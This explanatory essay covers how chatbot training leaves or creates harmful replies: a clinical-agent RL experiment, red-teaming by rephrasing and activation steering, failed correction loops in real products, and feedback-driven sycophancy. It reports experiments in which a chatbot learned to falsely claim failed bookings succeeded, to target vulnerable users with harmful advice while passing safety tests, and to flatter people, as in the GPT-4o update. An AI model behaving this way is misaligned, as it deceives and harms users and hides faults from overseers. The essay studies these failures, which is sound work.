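A medical experiment from November 2026 suggests that producing the right action fairly often is still not enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, to assess simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain, each with a hidden level of risk. The model could ask about 18 findings, one at a time, before choosing one of five actions, including emergency treatment. It was scored on how well the action suited the patient's risk, with 0.03 deducted for each question. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could calculate the best procedure exactly. For one patient with chest pain, the best procedure was to ask about four findings, including a heart-damage marker and low blood pressure, and then start emergency treatment.

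The model first learned by imitating example conversations, and the researchers deliberately left high-risk patients out of some versions of this training. When they removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment in any sampled attempt, so reinforcement learning would have had no successes to reinforce. When they kept 30% of them, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of attempts. The average score over all patients looked good, at 0.337, but the average for high-risk patients was −0.285.

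Murphy and Saenz then used two kinds of reinforcement learning to try to repair the version that had kept 30%. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's risk. The other trained the questioning and the final decision separately. They tested each resulting model on 200 new patients, 14 of them high-risk, with twelve attempts per patient.

| | Before | Extra reward for useful questions | Questions and decision trained separately |
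|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, high-risk patients | −0.285 | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| High-risk patients with at least one near-ideal attempt | 14 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Average score, all patients | 0.337 | 0.236 | 0.292 |
| Questions per patient | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Both methods avoided some of the worst outcomes for high-risk patients, but near-ideal attempts became much rarer. The authors conclude that reinforcement learning can repair a gap like this only if the model already produces the right behaviour sometimes, and that even then it may not. Training may instead strengthen an easier strategy close to the right one, such as asking very few questions or asking about everything.

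Rarity alone doesn't explain the failure, because the puzzle models learned from successes that were much rarer. One likely difference is that emergency treatment is right only for some patients, and the model has to ask several good questions to find out which. The repair attempts used only one small model, one run per method and 14 high-risk patients, so they show that reinforcement learning can fail to close such a gap, but not how often.

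In a related task about repeat prescriptions, the same researchers started from a model that already asked careful questions. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431, mostly by cutting the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

### Searching for harmful replies

Developers can fill a known gap in training by having people write good replies for the model to imitate, or by including more high-risk cases. To find other gaps, they use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. A tester who finds the right wording can get the model to frequently make a mistake that is otherwise very rare.

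Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had one model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. When the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rephrasing.

Suppose a tester discovers that the probability of the harmful reply "yes, stop today" rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20 when the user sounds desperate. A hundred samples with the desperate wording would have a 99.4% chance of including that reply at least once. Training would also push against it about 4,750 times as strongly on average, although the correction would still have to carry over to the ordinary wording.

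How people search for a model's mistakes can affect what it learns. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to provoke Anthropic's early assistant and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two replies. This pushed the conversations further into bad behaviour, which helped find weaknesses. But after the first turn, the data contained few really good answers to harmful requests, and the model could score well simply by refusing. In the antidepressant example, "I can't answer that" would beat "yes, stop today" but give the user no advice about tapering. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using more ordinary requests in the reinforcement learning, and hoped to have workers pick the best reply in future.

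Software can also search for harmful replies. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make such replies more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and then adjusted the count mathematically to estimate how often the original model would produce them. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial chatbots.

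Red-teaming reveals little about how common a fault will be in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts.

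### Fresh feedback on the current model

Developers can also have raters repeatedly judge replies from the newest model. This helps against over-optimisation and adds replies that a fixed set of comparisons lacks.

In their 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers repeated the cycle roughly once a week, adding the new comparisons to the old ones. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies less varied, they showed workers several versions of the model at once.

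To check whether the benefit came simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first learned mostly from comparisons of early models' replies, while two thirds of the second's comparisons involved replies from improved models, including those updated weekly. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second assistant. The experiment covered only helpfulness, so it is weaker evidence about harmful replies.

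Recent theory offers an explanation based on coverage, meaning how well the replies a model writes now represent those of an ideally trained model. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, using a number C that grows as coverage gets worse. With fixed comparisons from the starting model, the number needed to reach a small error ε grows like C/ε² in the worst case. With fresh comparisons in each round, it grows roughly like the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε), where R limits how far the ideal model can be from the starting one.

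For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 100,000 and about 3,900. The actual requirements include other factors, so the figures only illustrate the difference in growth. Training with fresh feedback needs less data because each round moves the model closer to the ideal, which makes its next replies more informative. But the first batch has to be large enough to make up for poor coverage at the start.

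The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that a simple mathematical form can describe the ideal model, and that the feedback is exact. If raters consistently favoured the answer "yes, stop today", the model would efficiently learn to give that answer from fresh feedback.

Coverage can also shrink during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a model starts reinforcement learning with the coverage it had after earlier training, but may not keep it, because the model learns from its own changing replies. This happened with the puzzle models, where unsuccessful training made the hammer even rarer.

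Training also has to cover the range of prompts a model will receive. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the error on new prompts shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Their result assumes that the true rewards are known and that additional prompts gradually cover the features that matter, but they note that real training prompts are often too similar to cover them all. Thousands of questions about the usual dose of an antidepressant might teach a model little about how to answer someone who has run out of tablets on holiday and asks whether to stop taking them.

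## What happens to a harmful output that nobody corrects?

A harmful output that nobody corrects keeps appearing at about the same rate, because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights. The number of people who receive it therefore grows with use. If a chatbot replies "yes, stop today" to 0.1% of questions about stopping an antidepressant, a million such questions will produce about 1,000 harmful replies (between about 940 and 1,060, 95% of the time), and the next million will produce about 1,000 more.

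The number of harmful replies before a fix depends on three things:

harmful replies = rate × questions per day × days until the fix reaches users

At a rate of 0.1% and 10,000 questions a day, the chatbot gives ten harmful replies a day, which is 300 in a month and 3,650 in a year. Halving the delay before correction prevents as many harmful replies as halving the rate. If a developer halves the rate but the number of questions triples, harmful replies still rise by half. Not everyone who receives a harmful reply is harmed, since some will ignore it or ask a pharmacist first.

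A model repeats a harmful output at a steady rate only while the questions and the text the developer adds around them stay much the same. The rate could rise even if the model's weights didn't change, for example if more of the people asking had run out of tablets and couldn't reach a doctor. In products that give the model web pages or documents to read, the rate can also change when those documents change. Errors can become more common if later models train on them or if the feedback rewards them.

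### Models with and without feedback

A pretrained model gives some idea of what happens when nobody has corrected a model's outputs. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with the pretrained GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

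Without the request for respectful language, InstructGPT was no longer less toxic than GPT-3. When the researchers asked for toxic text, its output was more toxic than GPT-3's. This makes sense because the raters had put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, so the model learned to follow instructions, including bad ones.

These are old models, and developers have since put much more safety data into post-training, so the gap between a pretrained model and a finished chatbot is probably wider now. But post-training still leaves some harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues found them by sampling thousands of answers from open models that looked safe on the first try. What happens to these outputs depends on whether anyone finds them after release.

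### Where a correction loop can break

A correction loop is the full path from a harmful output, through someone noticing and reporting it, to a change that the developer then checks. It can break in at least five places:

- Nobody notices that the output is harmful.
- Someone notices but doesn't report it.
- The report reaches nobody who can act on it.
- The developer fixes only the wording in the report.
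- The developer has a fix, but it waits for the next model.

Developers can hear about a common fault even when most users don't recognise or report it, because so many people see it. Suppose each person who gets a harmful reply has a 1% chance of both recognising and reporting it. A fault that produces 1,000 harmful replies will lead to about ten reports, but one that produces ten will lead to none about 90% of the time. Even if a report does arrive, the developer may try the question twenty times, get only safe answers and conclude that the harmful reply was a fluke.

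The 1% figure is invented, and it may be too high for medical advice. People ask whether they can stop an antidepressant because they don't know. Someone who follows the bad advice and feels low and sleepless four days later may think the depression has come back and never connect the symptoms with the chatbot.

A similar problem arose with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes at the top of search results. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that the summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Storyboard18 reported that readers could wrongly conclude their results were healthy, and Gizmodo notes that someone with liver disease might then put off follow-up care. A person reassured in this way has no reason to complain, and it took journalists and medical experts to spot the fault.

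Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from this information is largely invisible to public health institutions. No record of it exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers can't measure it. The claim about reporting is too strong if taken literally, since many chatbots have a thumbs-down button. But that feedback goes to the company that runs the chatbot, and doctors and regulators won't see it.

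### Few users report

New York City's MyCity chatbot provides unusually good figures on how many users give feedback. The city launched it in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. On 29 March 2024, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was telling businesses to break the law. It had told them, for example, that they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

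Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the city kept the chatbot online. By 2 April the city had added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. Mayor Eric Adams said that his staff had the whole story and were working on the problems. When reporters asked the chatbot on 2 April whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said they could, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

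The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The chatbot still had problems when city auditors examined it in 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that in July and August of that year, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, giving 50 a thumbs-down.

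From these numbers, the auditors put dissatisfaction at 71%, while the city's technology office said negative feedback hovered around 2.25% of all responses. Both figures probably come from much the same complaints, because 50 complaints are 71% of 70 pieces of feedback and about 2.3% of 2,200 responses. The auditors objected that the city was counting everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. They were right, but 71% isn't an error rate either, since annoyed users are probably more likely than satisfied ones to give feedback.

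The city also claimed accuracy of over 95% and almost no invented answers. The auditors recalculated the accuracy from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. If that range held for both months, roughly 160 to 330 answers were faulty, and users gave a thumbs-down to no more than 50 of them. So users reported at most about a third of the faulty answers, and perhaps far fewer.

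The operator's own checks also missed faults. The August monitoring reports recorded no inconsistent answers. Yet when the auditors asked the same question about business rubbish twice, the chatbot first said it had no information and then answered in detail. The auditors recommended structured testing to look for flaws. The technology office disagreed, saying it already did this, and told the auditors that a generative system may not always give consistent answers.

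The audit shows that the chatbot was still unreliable more than a year after the first report. Most of the failures were refusals and contradictions rather than illegal advice, though, so it doesn't show that the 2024 errors persisted. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and singled out closing it as a way to save money, and the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

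### Complaining to the chatbot does not file a report

A user who gets bad advice may tell the chatbot so. This can change the next reply, but it doesn't by itself notify anyone at the company. The chatbot may reply, "Thank you, I've passed this on to the team," because that is a likely continuation of the conversation. Unless the developer has connected the model to a tool that sends reports, it hasn't passed anything on.

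The app records a thumbs-down whatever the model writes. The developer may also find a written complaint by searching through conversations, but then the correction depends on the developer looking, and the user can't tell from the model's reply whether anyone will.

Chatbots are just as unreliable about their own past behaviour. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI tools. His complaint cites the tools' own "admission" that they had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not accuse its AI of constantly getting facts wrong and also rely on this figure. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the figure stand for now, because at that stage a claim only has to be possible. A chatbot normally has access only to the text in its context, not to a log of other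 people's conversations, so the number was probably invented too.

### Reports that reach nobody who can act

Two Munich publishers had trouble even delivering their complaint. They say that on 20 and 26 January 2026, searches for one company's name together with the German word for "scam" produced AI Overviews that linked them to fraud and subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam". The summaries had mixed in information about other companies, and the first source they cited didn't mention the publishers.

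According to the judgment of the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which the lawyers then filled in. On 10 February, by the publishers' account, a search still produced a summary similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

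By the time the court ruled, searches were producing different summaries, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that machine learning revisions had removed the disputed text, so there was no danger of it reappearing. The court still granted most of the injunction on 28 May, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It found that Google could have compared the summary with its sources but had not done so even after the publishers complained.

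Google also argued that readers could check the linked pages. The court answered that the summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people click on fewer links when an AI summary appears. Google told reporters that the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews are accurate, and it plans to appeal.

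The publishers had lawyers and a commercial reason to keep searching for their own name, but someone who received bad advice about an antidepressant would probably have neither. The court noted that the EU's AI Act, to the extent that it already applies, lets people complain to a supervisory authority. Users still have to know that something is wrong before they can complain.

In December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist, and he tagged the company and its chief executive. He says a Google employee contacted him the same day. The following February, according to his complaint, she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation.

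He says he then sent two notices to Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements by Google's AI tools between 14 August and 17 October, including invented sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions. Google has not argued that any of them were true. Its spokesperson said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023". In court, Google also pointed to the warnings it shows users about accuracy.

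No court has tested these allegations. In July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, but that means only that it could conceivably succeed. The contents of the two legal notices are not in the court record, so it isn't clear which statements Starbuck had asked Google to correct.

### Fixing only the reported wording

Storyboard18 reports that after the Guardian's article, Google removed the AI Overviews for two searches, one about the normal range for liver blood tests and one about the normal range for liver function tests. The Guardian then found that slightly different versions of these searches could still bring up a summary. Android Authority also reports that Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general. Google replied that it invests heavily in the quality of the summaries, particularly on health, and that the vast majority are accurate.

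How much a narrow fix achieves depends on how the harmful replies are spread across wordings of the question. At the earlier 0.1% rate for "yes, stop today", a million questions produce about 1,000 harmful replies. If all of them come from one wording, which makes up 1% of the questions and fails 10% of the time, blocking that wording removes the whole problem. If they are spread evenly across a hundred equally common wordings, blocking two of those wordings still leaves about 980 harmful replies. The developer can't tell from a single report which is the case.

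Small differences in wording can greatly affect the response. The New York City Comptroller's auditors asked MyCity about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer, but when they moved the word "kid" to the end, they got a detailed one. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors noted that this may most affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. A developer who tests a fix only with well-formed sentences would miss these users' problems.

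Randomness can also make a fix look better than it is. In April 2024 a tenants' lawyer asked the MyCity chatbot whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and it answered no. Reporters then asked it the same question twice and got two very different answers. The Markup suggested that the chatbot might be undergoing changes, but a language model's answers can also vary this much without any changes.

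Starbuck's case may involve a narrow fix too. The falsehood he reported in 2023 concerned a white supremacist, while most of those he lists from 2025 concern sexual misconduct and crime. Google could have corrected the first while its model kept generating false accusations when someone asked about him. Google's claim that it had addressed the old errors and Starbuck's claim that the problem had continued would then both be true.

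A developer who wants to be thorough can switch off a whole category of answers, but this also removes the good ones. Google could withdraw AI Overviews from health searches, or from Germany, and people would still have a search engine. Techdirt points out that this is harder with a chatbot, because the generated answers are the whole service.

### Waiting for the next version

A fix doesn't help users until the developer releases it. If a model gives a harmful reply ten times a day and the developer waits three months to release the retrained version, the old version will give about 900 more harmful replies. A temporary filter or an extra instruction can reduce that number.

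The release may not reach everyone at once either. A business that built a medical app on one named version keeps that version's faults until it switches. Fixed weights prevent the app from suddenly behaving differently, but they also preserve the harmful reply.

A new model may still have the old fault, because it may have learned from much of the same text and many of the same comparisons. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini in February 2024, and Starbuck argues that the two may share a flaw. Adams thought this possible, but nobody has yet shown it. A developer can check for the fault by saving the reported question in many wordings and asking it hundreds of times of each new version.

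The known dates in the four cases are as follows:

| Case | First report | Response | Last known recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | 29 March 2024 | Stronger warnings by 2 April 2024, some better answers later | 2025, when auditors still found inconsistent answers |
| Liver-test summaries | January 2026 | Google removed them for two searches that month | January 2026, with reworded searches |
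| Munich publishers | 2 February 2026 | Google pointed to an online form the same day and asked for more information on 24 February | 10 February 2026, by the publishers' account |
| Robby Starbuck | 13 December 2023 | An employee contacted him the same day | 17 October 2025, by his account, with different false claims |

The last column records the last time somebody checked and published the result, so a fault may have lasted longer than the table suggests. The cases are also unrepresentative, because each involved journalists, auditors or lawyers who kept checking, and the table can't include faults that nobody noticed.

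## When does the feedback itself teach harmful behaviour?

Feedback makes a harmful reply more common when that reply scores higher than the safe alternatives, whatever the reason for the score. Suppose someone who is tired of side effects asks a chatbot about stopping an antidepressant. The chatbot replies "yes, stop today", and the user presses thumbs-up because it sounded kind. The user meant to praise the tone, but the data contain only a thumbs-up for the whole reply, so training on it makes both the tone and the advice more likely.

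Some raters reward bad advice because they can't tell it is bad. But raters who know the facts can also teach harmful behaviour if they reward warmth, confidence or agreement. Most research on the problem concerns sycophancy, which is fairly easy to measure. Testers can ask the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion and compare the answers.

### When a behaviour grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. They start from the ideal solution, in which training multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(β × reward). If we call that factor the reply's weight, their theorem is:

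change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(behaviour, weight) / average weight

Here "behaviour" is 1 for a reply that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's replies. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average weight than the replies that don't. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes:

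change = p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / W

In this version, p is the starting rate, W₁ is the average weight of replies that show the behaviour, W₀ is the average weight of the others, and W is the average weight of all replies.

In the earlier example, the harmful reply scored four points below the safe one and almost vanished. Now suppose it scores one point above, the gap that fits if raters choose it 73% of the time. With β at 1 and the safe score set to 0, the safe reply has a weight of 1 and the harmful one a weight of e, or 2.718. The harmful reply starts at 5%, so the average weight is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.718, or 1.086. Training raises the harmful reply's share by 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.718 / 1.086, or 0.075, which takes it from 5% to about 12.5%.

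More pressure raises it further:

| β | Harmful replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 89% |

Repeated training has the same effect. If a developer trains three times at β = 1 with the same scores, starting each time from the latest model, the probability of the harmful reply rises from 5% to 12.5%, then 28%, then 51%.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the condition for a behaviour to grow is simply that the replies that show it score higher on average. The change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the gap in average reward. In the example, this approximation gives 5.5% at β = 0.1, which is almost exactly right, and 9.75% at β = 1, which is too low.

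Under stronger pressure, comparing average scores can give the wrong answer about whether harmful replies will become more common. Suppose every harmful reply scores 1, while 99% of safe replies score 0 and the other 1% score 5 because they are so good. The harmful replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.05. If they start as 5% of all replies, they rise to 7.2% at β = 0.5 but fall to 1.2% at β = 1.5, because the few excellent safe replies have grown to make up most of the output. The strange wording in the over-optimisation example spread in the same way, except that the rare high-scoring replies there were harmful.

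Even if most raters prefer agreement, it can still receive a lower average score than correction. This can happen when raters mildly prefer most of the agreeing replies but overwhelmingly reject a few of them.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition, using factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each question, the researchers had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored the replies with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

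The correcting replies had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them. A reward model that rates agreement with a user's mistake above a correction that often is a poor training signal. Style may explain part of the result, since the agreeing replies may also have sounded more encouraging. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion weights, and commercial developers often use much larger ones.

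The scores predicted how a different chatbot's replies changed when the researchers applied best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. As n grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The same chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for replies that endorse a user's false belief. The developer subtracts this amount from their reward:

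penalty = (1/β) × log(W₁ / W₀), or zero if W₁ is not larger than W₀

In the antidepressant example, the penalty is log(2.718), or one point. It cancels the harmful reply's advantage and leaves its rate at 5%. Of all the ways to prevent a rise, this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training, as measured by KL, so it should preserve most of what the model learns from the rest of the feedback. However, it won't bring the harmful reply below its starting rate. To reduce that rate to 0.1%, as in the original example, the developer would have to subtract five points.

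The paper proves these properties but doesn't train a model with the penalty. It cites earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal made best-of-n choices less sycophantic. The main difficulty is detecting agreement. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a chatbot can endorse one by what it leaves out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

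### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, whereas users who click a thumbs-up button judge answers to their own. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked also judges the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favour a reply that shares it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how badly this could go. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, to please simulated users. Other language models produced the users' ratings and, in two of the settings, their later messages. In each round the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and the researchers used KTO to make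 the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then started the next round. There were four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user strongly wants to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Say the booking succeeded, or put the user off booking |
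| Advice on a decision | The user is unsure about a harmful step | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

One group of conversations in the advice setting was about neglecting medication, which is close to the antidepressant example. Before this training, the chatbot was almost entirely harmless, apart from some replies in the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. The model varied its replies at random and the training strengthened whatever earned better ratings, so it learned to manipulate people without being shown how. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

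In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful advice, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In the main version, the background hinted that these users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints.

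The other 98% can't cancel out this small group's ratings, because training rewards a reply in a particular context. If the chatbot couldn't tell the two groups apart, encouraging harm would lose far more thumbs-up ratings than it gained. Once it can tell them apart, it can give each group the reply that group rewards.

This kind of targeting can make the average look better. Suppose the chatbot initially answers "yes, stop today" 5% of the time for every user. After training, it gives that answer to 90% of the vulnerable 2% of users and to 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 1.9%. A developer who checked only the overall rate would see it fall by more than half.

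Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem too, because the models' scores barely changed after the training. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

### Repairs that helped only in part

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the models' scores on the safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the fix had worked.

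The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This also avoided the bad rating for a failed booking, and the checking model was less likely to flag it as harmful.

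In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the antidepressant example, a filter might remove "yes, stop today" but allow "only you know what is right for your body". If users reward the second answer, training can move the chatbot towards the advice the filter was meant to stop.

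The researchers also let one trained model write private reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer checking it for bad intent might find only concern for the user's welfare. Written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model was deliberately deceiving anyone.

No real person took part in these experiments, and the simulated ratings may not resemble real ones. The paper acknowledges that the advice setting was unrealistic because it assumed that users who took the harmful step would have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly. It argues that the result doesn't depend on typical users being like this, because 2% of users was enough to produce it. Repeating the experiment with real people would also be very expensive and possibly unethical.

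That defence supports the limited conclusion that if some users reward harmful advice and the chatbot can recognise them, it can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit them. The experiments didn't measure how many real users would reward such advice. Most runs used user ratings as the only reward, whereas commercial developers combine them with other signals.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o used ratings from real users. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what went wrong.

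OpenAI usually tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines them into one model and tests that. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among others. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was the added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

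Adding a signal also reduces the influence of the existing ones. Suppose "yes, stop today" scores two points below the safe reply on the main reward but three points above it on users' ratings. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the harmful reply ends up one point behind, and at β = 1 training cuts its probability from 5% to 1.9%. If the shares change to 40% and 60% while the scores stay the same, the harmful reply ends up one point ahead and training raises its probability from 5% to 12.5%. OpenAI hasn't published the real figures, but it believes that the changes together weakened the main reward in roughly this way.

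The finished model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score well in both training and the A/B test, so the test was a poor check for flattery.

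The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style, but none specifically reported sycophancy. The company weighed their unease against the good test results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

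Once released, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI monitored early use for two days, changed the system prompt, and then restored the old version. It could correct the fault quickly because it still had the old weights and the fault was obvious. A version that flattered only 2% of its users would probably have stayed in use longer.

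OpenAI's two explanations differ in emphasis. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In its fuller account, dated 2 May, it said that each of the changes may have played a part once they were combined. OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, the obvious way to test how much that signal mattered.

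The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give long-term user satisfaction more weight. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. That last change matters most here because the company had launched the model on the strength of its popularity with users.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Newer studies suggest that preference training, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, is only part of the cause of sycophancy, although many researchers blame it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose makers had published a copy after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model gives up correct answers when challenged, agrees with users' opinions, and sides with users who ask for personal advice.

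Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. After learning from example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Tülu 3 scored 47.5% on the personal-advice test after pretraining, 74.5% after the example answers and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The average change across all nine was close to zero.

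The largest later increase on any test occurred during OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewarded answers a program could check rather than answers people preferred. The model became 11.7 points more likely to agree with users' opinions.

These findings don't completely rule out preference data as a cause. In all three models' training data, the preferred answers scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones on a measure based on the models' internal activity. Many of the example answers were also written by other chatbots that had been through preference training themselves. The tendency to agree could therefore have started with human raters and reached the new models through these examples. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this, and their models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights.

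In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why earlier studies disagreed. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. When a question came with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards B. They shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. This is unsurprising, since an expert's claim in ordinary text is often good evidence of what comes next.

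To test whether models give in during a conversation, the researchers let each model answer, then objected without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The models were already giving in after they had learned from example answers. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2, so the effect depends on how the developer does the preference training.

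A sycophantic model may agree with a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think I can just stop my antidepressant, right?" It may also give a safe answer and then abandon it when the user replies "Are you sure?" Removing every comparison that rewards flattery from the preference data might not fix either problem.

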